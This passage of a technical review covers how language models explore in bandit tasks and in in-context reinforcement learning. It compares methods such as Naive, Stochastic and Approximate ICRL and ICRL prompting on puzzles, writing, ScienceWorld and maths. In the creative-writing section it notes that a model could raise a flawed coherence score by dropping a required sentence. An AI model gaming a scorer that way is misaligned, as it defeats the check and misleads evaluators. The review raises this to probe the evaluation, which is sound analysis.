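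The tests used bandits with 5 or 20 options and a contextual bandit built from real film ratings, where the model recommended one of 10 or 30 films to each new user. The model did better with the support than with raw histories. Showing it records of UCB runs also helped, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights). In the contextual bandit, a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to UCB's performance. The main comparison uses the best result from each category of method, which probably overstates the performance of categories with more variants.

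These gains show that models can follow an exploration strategy when a program summarises the earlier results for them. Such summaries are less useful in the ICRL loop. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that in a contextual bandit with many possible inputs, the agent may see each combination of input and action only a few times, so an average for each combination summarises very little. The problem is worse in a programming task, where every attempt can be different and there is no fixed list of options to count.

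### Greediness, repetition and ignored calculations

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, separated several causes of the failure using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They first measured the share of buttons each model tried in 50 rounds, averaged over 64 bandits. With ten buttons and step-by-step reasoning, the 2B model tried 40% and the two larger models 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten rounds, and with 20 buttons even the largest tried only 45%. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness because the models favoured the best of the few buttons they had tried.

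To measure the effect of repetition separately, they wrote artificial histories of random button presses in which the last press was repeated up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. They call this frequency bias and suggest that it comes from training models to imitate text. The 27B model chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance, but it was still greedy. Larger models may therefore be less vulnerable to the copying part of the feedback loop, at least in bandits. This still needs to be tested on longer answers, because a 9B model often reproduced earlier attempts in the programming experiments of Kwon and colleagues.

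The most surprising result is what Schmied and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap. They asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's value and then act on the result. It identified the button with the highest value in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). They defined the greedy choice as the button with the highest UCB value among those the model had already tried, so it differs from the correct choice only when the correct button is untried. In most of these cases, then, the model had correctly worked out that it should try a new button but pressed one it had already tried.

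Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. After 30,000 updates, the 2B model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. When the history repeated the most frequent button up to ten times, the model chose that button 35% of the time, down from 70% before fine-tuning, but it still chose it often when there were many repetitions. Adding a bonus of 1 during training each time the model tried a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

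The largest improvement came from making the agent try every button once at the start, which is much simpler and needs no training. With that change, the 27B model almost matched UCB. It could evidently choose well once it had seen a result for each button, so its main weakness was failing to try them all on its own. Schmied and colleagues acknowledge, though, that fifty rounds is a short test for 20 buttons. The method also only works when there are few enough options to try each one, which isn't the case when a model is writing a proof or an essay.

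### Newer models, option names and negative rewards

Most of the stronger models tested in the 2026 studies still get stuck on one answer. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on bandits with two options, "Planet X" and "Planet Y", in 200 runs of 100 trials per condition. In one condition, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. At the lowest randomness setting, 90–97% of runs had the model choosing the same planet in at least 80% of trials. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

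When both planets are equally rewarding, sticking to one doesn't lower the expected reward, so this result shows a habit but no loss in performance. In the other condition, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, and the models picked X in at least 95% of trials at the same setting. But they almost always chose X first in either condition, so the design didn't test whether they could recover from starting with the worse planet. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first.

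More randomness was a poor substitute for exploration. When Wang and colleagues set it to the maximum, Gemini's reward in the second condition fell from 74 to 50 per 100 trials. They attribute the drop to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid. A more likely cause is that Gemini now switched planets after about half of its losses and a third of its wins, so it kept leaving the better option.

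*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, the most capable model in these bandit studies, along with GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each choice, it saw how often it had used each helper and how well that helper had done. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to use one helper for nearly the whole run, often the worse one. UCB mostly favoured the better helper.

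Picking the wrong helper is a minor mistake here. A model that stays with the worse helper for all 50 rounds gets only five fewer correct answers on average. The mistake is also hard to avoid, because even with 25 trials of each helper, the observed difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 14 points, larger than the true gap of 10. The more informative result is that most models stopped exploring within a few rounds, when they had very little evidence. Instructions to explore may not fix this. In a more complex test, where several models chose which of the others to consult, an explicit instruction to balance exploration and exploitation often led to worse results than picking at random.

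In most of these bandits, the options had neutral names such as X and Y. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) compared random names with meaningful ones, using three options with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The options were named either with random strings such as "f4tjo5" or with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which either matched the rewards or had the top and bottom names swapped. The prompt was adapted from the one that worked for GPT-4, with summarised history and reasoning.

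The table shows regret as a fraction of the maximum possible, so 0 means that the model always took the best option and 1 means that it always took the worst. Choosing at random would give 0.5. The ranges cover three stories, about a bandit, a farm and a clothing shop, with ten runs per condition. Rewards had no noise here, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one.

| Chooser | Random names | Helpful rank names | Misleading rank names |
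|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | – | – |

With random names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB. With misleading ones, Qwen and OLMo did much worse than chance, and in the clothing shop OLMo took the worst option essentially every time. Gemini was largely unaffected by the misleading ranks. But its regret also rose to 0.56 when the clothing shop's misleading names relied on general knowledge about which clothes would suit the customer.

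A model may also never try an answer because its name looks unpromising, which is a cause of collapse unrelated to the history. In a classification task like Banking77, where the labels are ordinary words, skipping such answers will usually help, since the most plausible label is often right. It hurts when the dataset uses a label in an unexpected way.

Austin and colleagues also found that the models explored substantially more when the rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75), although the gaps between the options were the same as before. Negative rewards made the models much less likely to follow the names. To examine the effect of sign more closely, Austin and colleagues forced the first choice, returned a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched. They suggest that models have learned from ordinary text what scale to expect, so a positive number looks like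 success and a negative one like failure.

A simpler rule, treating every untried option as worth 0, would produce the same behaviour. Any positive reward would then make the current option look better than the untried ones, and any negative reward would make it look worse. Under either rule, adding a constant to every score could change how much a model explores, even though the best option stays the same.

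### Too little exploration, or too many mistakes?

Monea and colleagues changed their emphasis in explaining why Naive ICRL, which keeps every answer in the prompt, barely improves. In the abstract of the first version of their paper, from October 2024, they called poor exploration the root cause of the method's degeneration, although they also mentioned trouble with negative rewards in the introduction. In the final version, they put more weight on the wrong answers. They argue that because Naive+ works and Naive doesn't, the episodes with negative reward must be what makes Naive fail. They still describe exploration as necessary for any ICRL.

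Their tests of sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, give some support to each diagnosis. Naive did poorly at every temperature they tried, so adding randomness alone doesn't fix it. Naive+ was stable at low temperatures but levelled off at lower accuracy, while higher temperatures sometimes improved its accuracy further but led to sudden drops. Lack of exploration therefore seems to limit a model even when its prompt contains no mistakes. But a higher temperature also produces more wrong answers, all of which Naive adds to the prompt, so raising the temperature changes both suspected causes at once.

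The two diagnoses may also describe the same process. If a model copies the labels in its prompt regardless of the verdicts, then a hundred rejected answers of "verify top up" make "verify top up" more likely, and the model explores less because of its mistakes. Several tests could separate the possibilities:

- **Count the labels.** Monea and colleagues have published their experimental logs. If poor exploration comes first, the number of different labels that the model produces should fall before accuracy does.
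- **Take the model's choices out of the loop.** An experimenter could write a prompt with correct examples of every label and then add wrong ones. If accuracy on new queries falls, the mistakes do harm even when the model has nothing left to discover.
- **Vary the mistakes.** The wrong examples could either all use a few labels or be spread evenly over all of them. Copying of frequent labels predicts much more harm from the concentrated version. If the harm comes from seeing queries paired with false labels, the two versions should do similar damage.
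- **Force some exploration.** In the live loop, the program could replace one answer in ten with a random label and otherwise leave Naive unchanged. TREC would suit this test because it has only six labels. Over 5,000 queries, the forced answers would add about 80 correct examples, assuming that the model sees them as its own. With Banking77's 77 labels, a random guess would almost never be right.

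The evidence so far suggests that both wrong answers in the prompt and poor exploration contribute. The wrong answers explain most of the gap between Naive and Naive+, since removing them helps so much. Poor exploration better explains why Naive+ levels off at low temperatures and why Phi collapsed when it was shown only correct answers. To fix poor exploration, a method has to vary what the model tries without filling its prompt with mistakes. Showing the model a random part of its history is meant to do this.

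## Why does showing a random part of the history help?

Showing a model a random part of its history probably helps because it keeps any single set of early successes from shaping every later answer. Stochastic ICRL uses this idea. It first appeared as "Explorative ICRL" in *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the original version of the paper by Monea and colleagues. In eight of the ten main runs, it finished with higher accuracy than Naive+, which shows the model every success that fits. Its accuracy was 8 points higher on average over all ten runs, although part of that difference may come from the two methods using different temperatures.

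### The procedure

Stochastic ICRL stores only correct episodes, as Naive+ does, but the program builds a new prompt for each query:

1. It starts an empty prompt.
2. It goes through the stored episodes from oldest to newest and adds each one with a fixed probability, independently of the others. This is the keep probability, which was 0.1 in the main runs.
3. If the prompt is too long for the context window, it removes episodes at random until the prompt fits.

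With a keep probability of 1, this method is the same as Naive+, except that Naive+ drops the oldest episodes when the window is full.

If the store holds 5,000 successes, a prompt contains about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 21. Each episode has a 0.1 × 0.1 chance of appearing in two successive prompts, so the two share only about 50 episodes, and the model rarely answers twice from the same evidence. These figures are close to those of the real experiment, in which Llama finished its Banking77 run with 5,387 stored successes and its prompts never came close to filling the context window.

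Early in a run, many prompts contain no examples. With ten successes stored, this is true of 35% of prompts (0.9¹⁰), and the model answers those queries as if the run had just started.

### What the random draw changes

Suppose a store has come to hold 30 examples of "lost or stolen card" and one of "card arrival". Every Naive+ prompt shows the model all 31. A random tenth of the store contains about three examples of "lost or stolen card", and about 4% of prompts contain none. The "card arrival" example appears in only one prompt in ten, but in those prompts it is outnumbered by about three to one instead of 30 to one.

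On average, though, random selection doesn't change the balance of labels, and the average share of "card arrival" in a non-empty prompt is still one in 31. If the model chose labels in proportion to their share of the prompt, random selection wouldn't help. It can help if the model favors the majority label disproportionately in a lopsided prompt, for example by almost always giving that label at 30 to 1 but not at 3 to 1. It can also help if the model relies more on its own reading of the query when it has few examples. In either case, the model occasionally gives a rare label, and each time that label is correct, another example of it is added to the store.

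It is well known that small changes to a prompt, even meaningless changes of style, can change a language model's answer. Monea and colleagues use this weakness to justify showing the model a random part of the history. Developers usually try to suppress this sensitivity, but here it provides variety without extra effort, because a different set of examples tends to produce a different guess.

### Random prompts or random words?

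Raising the sampling temperature is the more obvious way to vary a model's answers. The program divides the model's token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, an option that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely.

Raising the temperature can work very badly when there are many labels. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model chooses a label in one step, giving the top label a probability of 92.4% and each of the other 76 labels 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the top label falls to 29%, and the rest of the probability is spread evenly over the other 76, most of which make no sense for the query. Showing a random part of the history varies the answer in a more useful way, because each guess is still based on some correct examples.

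Monea and colleagues ran Naive+ at a temperature of 2.0, which gave the best mix of accuracy and stability in their tests, but left Stochastic ICRL at the standard 1.0 without tuning it, so the two methods are hard to compare. The accuracy tests evidently used the same temperatures as the runs, since Llama's accuracy was lower with Naive+ before either method had stored anything. Some of the final gap may therefore come from noisier sampling during the test rather than from Naive+ having learned less. Testing the finished Naive+ prompts at a temperature of 1.0 would show how much.

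The tests of the keep probability are a fairer comparison, because they vary how much of the history the model sees without changing the temperature. Both Llama and Phi-3.5-mini did poorly with a keep probability of 1.0, especially Phi. Intermediate values worked best, and very low ones left too few examples in the prompt. Monea and colleagues chose 0.1, partly because shorter prompts run faster. At that setting, Phi also learned on every dataset, improving on its starting accuracy by between 9 points (on TREC) and 55 points (on CLINC150).

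Random selection helps even when the program keeps both right and wrong answers. In the comparison described earlier, Llama under this condition finished 27 points higher on Banking77 with a random tenth of the history than with the full history, and 41 points higher on CLINC150. The temperatures differed here too, and the window could hold only about the most recent sixth of the 10,000 Banking77 episodes, while the random tenth drew on all of them. Still, these differences are much larger than the gap between the methods when both keep only successes, so variety seems to matter most when the history includes mistakes.

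### Steadier learning

The clearest advantage of Stochastic ICRL over Naive+ is that its accuracy rises more steadily. The table shows the rank correlation between accuracy and the number of steps (the median over the seven sizes of Qwen2.5).

| Dataset | Naive | Naive+ | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | −0.22 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| CLINC150 | −0.46 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| NLU | −0.49 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
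| TREC | −0.50 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| TREC-fine | −0.50 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Stochastic ICRL was steadier than Naive+ at every model size on the first three datasets (21 of 21 comparisons), but in only 7 of 14 comparisons on the two TREC datasets. The TREC runs were half as long, so each correlation was calculated from about ten measurements.

A high correlation also doesn't necessarily mean good performance. If accuracy rises quickly and then fluctuates around a high level, the correlation is low, because small random changes scramble the order of the later measurements. For example, with the 72B model on TREC-fine, Naive+ had a correlation of 0.97 and finished at 70.6% accuracy, while Stochastic ICRL had a correlation of 0.60 and finished at 76.4%.

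### Keeping a few prompts instead of building new ones

Using a fresh prompt for every query takes a lot of compute, because a language model can reuse its saved intermediate calculations only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. Naive and Naive+ prompts repeat the earlier text in this way until the context window fills up. Two random selections almost never begin with the same text, so the model has to process each prompt from the beginning.

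Approximate ICRL is the version mentioned earlier that needs less compute. The program keeps *K* prompts, usually eight, and only adds to them. It adds each success to each prompt with a probability of 0.1. For Llama on Banking77, this reduced the number of tokens to process from 102 million to about 540,000, a factor of 190. Across both models and all five datasets, the factor ranged from 93 to 278.

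These counts assume unlimited memory for saved calculations. With the memory Monea and colleagues had, Stochastic ICRL ran significantly faster than Naive+ because its prompts were a tenth as long. Approximate ICRL has no efficient way to continue once its growing prompts fill the context window.

Llama lost little from the approximation. It finished at about 62% on Banking77 and 81% on CLINC150, compared with 66.0% and 81.4% under Stochastic ICRL. Phi with eight prompts collapsed, as described earlier. Approximate ICRL kept using the biased prompt for about one query in eight, whereas Stochastic ICRL would have discarded it after one answer.

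It is not obvious how the bias spread to the other prompts. If the 77 Banking77 labels are equally common, a prompt that always produces the same label is right about once in 77 tries. It would receive about 125 of 1,000 queries and add one or two successes to the pool, far too few to outweigh those from prompts that still vary their labels. Either Phi is extremely sensitive to a few repeated examples, or the other prompts were already close to collapse for separate reasons.

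Using only a few prompts also loses evidence. With eight prompts, a success has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of appearing in none of them, in which case it is permanently lost. With 32 prompts, roughly the number Phi needed, the chance is about 3%.

### Are shorter prompts simply easier to use?

Random selection varies the prompt and also makes it a tenth as long. It might help simply because the model can use 500 examples better than several thousand.

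The supervised ceiling is strong evidence against this. Llama's prompt was as full as possible in that test, yet its accuracy was higher than with Stochastic ICRL on every dataset. Llama can evidently handle a very long prompt when the examples cover the labels well. Naive+ prompts are just as long and their examples just as correct, so the problem is more likely which examples they contain.

Tests with smaller context windows support the same conclusion. Monea and colleagues limited Llama to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, enough for only 34 or 74 episodes from Banking77 and 60 or 126 from CLINC150. Longer prompts generally did better, which is unsurprising because even the 8,000-token prompts were too short to hold one example of each label.

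The same tests compared three ways of trimming a prompt that is too long: removing episodes at random, keeping the oldest, and keeping the newest. Keeping the oldest worked best and keeping the newest worked worst, but the differences were small. Recent episodes therefore have no special value in this task, because a correct label for a bank query is as useful from round 50 as from round 5,000.

The best evidence that variety matters comes from Phi, which collapsed when Approximate ICRL used eight prompts but learned when it used 32. The filter and the keep probability were the same in both cases. The expected prompt length was also the same, because each prompt receives a tenth of the successes regardless of how many prompts there are.

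Another variant produced a similar result by accident. Monea and colleagues tried choosing among the eight prompts in proportion to the probability that the random draws would have produced each one. With a keep probability of 0.1, each extra episode makes a prompt nine times less probable, so the program soon used the same prompt almost every time. Llama's final accuracy was 55% on Banking77 and 73% on CLINC150, compared with 62% and 81% when all eight prompts were equally likely to be chosen. But the weighting also favours the prompt with the fewest examples, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

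### Does it imitate Thompson sampling?

A more ambitious explanation is that random selection makes the model explore in roughly the same way as Thompson sampling, a good bandit algorithm. Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another. For each option, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how good that option might be, given the results so far (the posterior). Before each choice, it draws one value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw.

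In the earlier example, the better button has failed on its only trial and the worse one has succeeded on four of nine. If the agent starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the better button has a (6 × 7)/(11 × 12) chance of getting the higher draw, or about 32%. An agent using Thompson sampling therefore presses the better button in about a third of rounds, and less and less often if that button keeps failing.

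Calculating a posterior is often impractical, and the bootstrap is a common substitute. It usually involves drawing a random sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the estimate. Repeating this shows how much the estimate depends on the particular data collected. An agent can explore by drawing one such sample before each choice and taking the option that looks best in it. Stochastic ICRL looks very similar, except that it gives the random sample to a language model instead of calculating an estimate from it.

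Showing a random part of the history only partly resembles Thompson sampling. The average of a random 500 of 5,000 results varies three times as much as the real uncertainty left after all 5,000, so showing a random tenth should lead to more exploration than Thompson sampling would. The bootstrap also works badly for options that have rarely been tried. The better button has only one result, a zero, so every new sample gives it an average of zero, and the agent returns to it only in the rare case of a tie. The usual remedy is to add a few invented results for each option.

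Stochastic ICRL has a worse version of this problem because it discards failures. The store has no record of a label that has failed 50 times, just as it has none of a label the model has never tried. Resampling the successes can't lead the model to try either one. Only the model's own knowledge of what a label might mean can do that, helped by prompts with few or no examples. In this respect the random draw does less than Thompson sampling, which keeps track of failures.

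An October 2026 study addresses a related question, but not for pretrained language models. In Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, the subjects are transformers built for the purpose, trained only on records of bandit problems. The main one, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it should behave as a posterior sampler. Chen and colleagues tested two properties that any such sampler must have:

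- **Only the relevant totals matter.** In a simple bandit, these are how often the agent has tried each option and the total reward from it. Reordering the history shouldn't change the probability of any action.
- **Beliefs have no predictable drift.** If the network simulates its own future choices and rewards, its action probabilities afterwards should, on average, equal the ones it has now. An agent that expects to change its mind in a known direction should already have done so.

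The original network can't predict rewards, so only the first test applied to it. Chen and colleagues trained two variants to which both tests applied. All three networks failed every version of the first test. One variant failed every version of the second, and the other failed all but two. Redesigning the network to ignore the order of the history didn't fix the problem, because its choices still changed when the researchers replaced individual rewards but kept each option's average about the same.

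Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect even a slight deviation, so the tiny *p*-values don't show that the deviations were large. In some settings the networks' rewards were still close to those of Thompson sampling, so a method can get about as much reward as a posterior sampler without sampling from the posterior.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Falck, Wang and Holmes used the no-drift property to argue that in-context learning in the pretrained models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral is not Bayesian. This counts against the idea that a prompted model samples from a posterior by itself. It doesn't rule out the bootstrap account of Stochastic ICRL, in which the program supplies the randomness and the model only has to make a sensible guess from the examples it gets.

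An experimenter could test the bootstrap account directly, with little compute, by giving the model the same query with 100 different random prompts and counting the distinct answers. If the account is right, answers should vary most for labels with few stored examples and less as examples accumulate. If they vary just as much for labels with many examples, the random draw is adding noise that happens to be useful.

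### Why keeping only the last three attempts hurts

Song and colleagues found that ICRL prompting, in which the model repeats one task, worked less well when the prompt contained only the last three attempts. They also tested Qwen3-32B on competition mathematics with context windows of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and it solved 40.0%, 43.3% and 46.7% of the problems. Each increase is only one problem in 30, so this is weak evidence that more history helps.

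This doesn't contradict the success of random selection, because a short window and a random sample do nearly opposite things to the history.

| | Last three attempts | Random tenth of 5,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in a prompt | 3 | about 500 |
| Shared with the previous prompt | 2 of 3 | about 50 of 500 |
| Chance of seeing a stored episode from 100 rounds ago | none | 10% |
| Failed attempts | included | excluded |

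If each prompt shows only the three most recent episodes, older ones soon disappear, yet two-thirds of each prompt still comes from the one before. Randomly sampling the full history changes most of the prompt each time and keeps every episode available for later prompts. Over 50 prompts, a given stored success has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once.

The tasks also differ. No single episode matters much in the stream of bank queries, but when the model repeats one task, one attempt may be far better than the rest, and a window of three drops it three rounds later. Forgetting also undermines the instructions in one version of the method, where Song and colleagues tell the model every other round to produce something completely different from all its previous attempts. A model that sees only three of those attempts can repeat an older failure because nothing in its context shows that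 it has already tried it.

For the same reasons, showing a random tenth of the history might also do badly on a repeated task. After 50 attempts, a prompt would contain about five, and the best one would be missing nine times out of ten. A compromise would be to always show the best few attempts along with a random selection of the others, so that the model sees its best work every time but not always the same history. Neither Song and colleagues nor Monea and colleagues tried this.

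## Do numerical scores improve open-ended work?

Models often do better at puzzles, stories and simulated experiments when their prompts include earlier attempts with numerical scores. But the largest gains come from a single study, and some of them may be due to extra computation or unusually informative scores. Song and colleagues first posted that study in May 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its tasks have too many possible answers for a model to try each one, unlike the earlier experiments, in which models chose labels or buttons.

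### How ICRL prompting works

ICRL prompting gives the model its earlier attempts at a task and their rewards, then asks it either to explore (give a completely different answer) or to exploit (aim for a higher reward). ICRL Preset alternates between the two instructions, while ICRL Autonomous offers both in every round and lets the model choose. Song and colleagues left out written advice and did not select the best attempts, so that the numbers would be the only feedback.

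They used a different combination of model, scorer and final measure for each task:

| Task | Model | Source of the reward | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 rates each step | A program checks whether the result is 24 |
| Creative writing | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 rates coherence from 1 to 10 | A model compares pairs of texts |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4.1 mini | The simulation awards points | The same points |
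| AIME and HMMT | Three open models, one of them in two modes | A separate model judges the final answer | A program compares the answer with the official one |

### The Game of 24

The prompt for this puzzle contains more feedback than the phrase "scalar reward" suggests. Here is a shortened version of an example from the paper, with simplified wording:

```
Numbers: 4, 9, 10, 13
  10 - 4 = 6     leaves 6, 9, 13     Reward: 3
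  13 - 6 = 7     leaves 7, 9         Reward: 0
  9 * 7 = 63     leaves 63           Reward: 0
  Result: 63                         Reward: 3

Numbers: 4, 9, 10, 13
  9 + 10 = 19    leaves 4, 13, 19    Reward: 3
  19 - 13 = 6    leaves 4, 6         Reward: 3
  6 + 4 = 10     leaves 10           Reward: 0
  Result: 10                         Reward: 6

Instruction: use these attempts to earn a higher reward.
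Task: make 24 from the four numbers with + - * /
```

The scorer looks at the numbers left after each step and gives 3 if they can surely still make 24, 1 if they probably can and 0 if they can't. The number beside the result is the sum of the step scores. In the second attempt, the step scores show that the first two steps were fine and the mistake came at the end, which a single score of 6 for the whole attempt would not have shown. The model only has to multiply 6 by 4 instead of adding them.

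GPT-4.1 also does some of the solving when it scores. To give a score of 3 to a step that leaves 4 and 6, it has to calculate that they multiply to 24. The next attempt benefits from part of that work through the score, although the score doesn't reveal the operation. ICRL prompting therefore uses extra computation that independent attempts don't have, even though no information comes from outside the model.

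The table shows the percentage of 100 puzzles solved. The repeated methods had 50 attempts at each puzzle.

| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 6% |
| One long answer with retries | 47% |
| Reflexion | 44% |
| Self-Refine | 47% |
| Best-of-N | 49% |
| ICRL Autonomous | 84% |
| ICRL Preset | 90% |

The 6% starting point is low partly because the prompt tells the model not to retry after a wrong answer. When Song and colleagues instead asked for a long chain of reasoning with retries, GPT-4.1 solved 47% in a single pass, as many as Self-Refine solved in 50 rounds. A large gain over 6% is therefore easy to get, but the gain over 49% is much harder to attribute to a low starting point.

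Oddly, the puzzle shown above also appears, with its solution, among the five worked examples in the paper's task description. If the test set included it, the model could have copied the answer. But the overlap would help every method that used this description, so it can't explain a 41-point gap.

### What the running maximum hides

The figures for the repeated methods are running maxima, so a puzzle counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts was right. For Best-of-N, Song and colleagues used the true checker to pick the best answer, which has the same effect.

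GPT-4.1 solved about 6% of the puzzles with one attempt at each, and Best-of-N solved 49% with 50 independent attempts at each. If every puzzle had the same 6% chance of being solved on each attempt, 50 attempts would solve 1 − 0.94⁵⁰ of them, or about 95%. The 6% is a rough estimate from 100 puzzles, but even a 2% chance per attempt would give 64%. GPT-4.1 must therefore have a reasonable chance on some puzzles and almost none on others. For example, if it had a 12% chance on half the puzzles and no chance on the rest, one attempt would solve 6% on average and 50 attempts would solve almost exactly half.

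This makes the 90% more impressive. ICRL Preset solved 41 more puzzles than Best-of-N. Independent attempts probably had little chance on these, so something in the prompt must have changed what the model tried.

The running maximum doesn't show whether the attempts got better or only more varied. A model that can see its failures and is told to avoid them repeats itself less, so its running maximum would rise faster even if a typical attempt were no better than the first. Variety is probably not the whole explanation, since Song and colleagues found that the instruction to explore did much worse without rewards.

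They also plot the success rate at each attempt. For Best-of-N, this curve should stay roughly flat, because no attempt affects the next. ICRL Preset reaches the highest success rate here too, and its curve zigzags as the instruction alternates. The dips make sense, because a model told to give a completely different answer must avoid even a correct one it has already found.

But the success rate can also rise through copying. Once a correct solution is in the prompt, the model can repeat it in every exploitation round, so solved puzzles accumulate. A better measure would be the chance of success on the next attempt among puzzles the model has not yet solved. With independent attempts, this chance falls over time because the easier puzzles drop out first. If it stayed level or rose under ICRL prompting, copying couldn't be the reason. Song and colleagues don't report this measure, but they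 could calculate it from their records.

### Creative writing

In the writing task, the model receives four unrelated sentences and has to write four short paragraphs, each ending with one of them. The difficulty is making the paragraphs form a coherent story. One set of sentences includes a complaint about a lack of milk for cereal and the line "I'm a living furnace."

Song and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, which has a language model compare two texts and corrects for that model's preference for longer ones. The table shows how often ICRL prompting won across 100 writing tasks, with standard errors.

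| Opponent | Win rate of ICRL prompting |
|---|---|
| Reflexion | 59.5% ± 3.5 |
| One answer with long reasoning | 78.4% ± 2.0 |
| Self-Refine | 86.3% ± 3.0 |
| Best-of-N | 93.8% ± 1.0 |

For ICRL prompting, this comparison used the fiftieth text, whatever its score, rather than the running maximum. For Reflexion and Best-of-N, it used the highest-scoring text out of 50. The results therefore show that ICRL prompting's late texts were good, at least according to the judge.

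Surprisingly, ICRL prompting beat Best-of-N, which uses only the scores to choose one of 50 texts, more often than it beat a single text written after long reasoning. Choosing from 50 texts should help if the scores are good. Either the long reasoning improved the writing a great deal, or the coherence scores matched the judge's preferences poorly. In the second case, Best-of-N would be a weak baseline.

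There is some reason to doubt the scores, because the scoring prompt doesn't include the four required sentences. It contains the story, a fixed reference paragraph about a quiet dawn, and an instruction to compare their coherence. A writer could therefore raise the score by dropping a required sentence that makes the story less coherent, such as the line about the furnace. The final judge is supposed to assess how well a text follows the assignment, so the high win rates suggest that this didn't happen often, but they don't rule it out in longer runs.

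Song and colleagues extended the run by 50 rounds for ICRL Preset and Self-Refine. The coherence score kept rising with ICRL Preset, while with Self-Refine it levelled off and then declined. They suggest that Self-Refine suffered from its growing context, but ICRL Preset's context grows too. They report only the coherence score for the extra rounds, so it is unclear whether the stories kept improving by any other standard.

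ICRL prompting's advantage over Self-Refine was much smaller with open models. Self-Refine's win rate was 46.0% with Qwen3-32B, 30.2% with the same model in reasoning mode, 45.5% with Llama 4 Maverick and 52.0% with Phi-4. These appear to be win rates against ICRL prompting, whose own entry is always 50. If so, ICRL prompting narrowly lost to Self-Refine on Phi-4, and the 86% from GPT-4.1 isn't typical.

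### ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science in which an agent moves between rooms and handles objects to complete an experiment. Song and colleagues used all 30 of its tasks. Each attempt takes many steps, and the simulation awards points when the agent reaches a subgoal, up to 100. The table shows the best total so far, averaged over the tasks. ReAct is a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

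| Method | Points |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 69 ± 1.4 |
| Reflexion | 74 ± 1.1 |
| Best-of-N | 75 ± 1.2 |
| Self-Refine | 83 ± 0.9 |
| ICRL Autonomous | 87 ± 0.8 |
| ICRL Preset | 88 ± 0.7 |

The lead over Self-Refine is only 4 or 5 points here, but the comparison is fairly good because Self-Refine and Reflexion also had access to the rewards when generating comments. Song and colleagues report a lead of about 20% over the baselines on the current attempt's score after enough rounds.

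These points are the most trustworthy rewards in the study because they come from the simulation, not from a model's opinion. But they also strongly hint at which moves to keep. In one example, the agent has to change the state of water. It earns 3 points for going to the bathroom and 66 for focusing on the water in the toilet, then runs out of steps with a total of 71. The next attempt starts with the same two moves and ends with 69, so the agent keeps most of its score without making any progress on the rest of the experiment.

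An average of 88 points therefore doesn't mean that 88% of the experiments succeeded. Song and colleagues also plot the share of tasks completed, which ICRL prompting raises more than the other methods do.

### Competition mathematics

AIME and HMMT are difficult American competitions for high school students. The program put the model's earlier answers and their reasoning into the prompt, and asked the model either to try a new method or to refine its best answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

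| Model | Test | Base | Self-Refine | Reflexion | ICRL prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
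| Phi-4 | HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4 | AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

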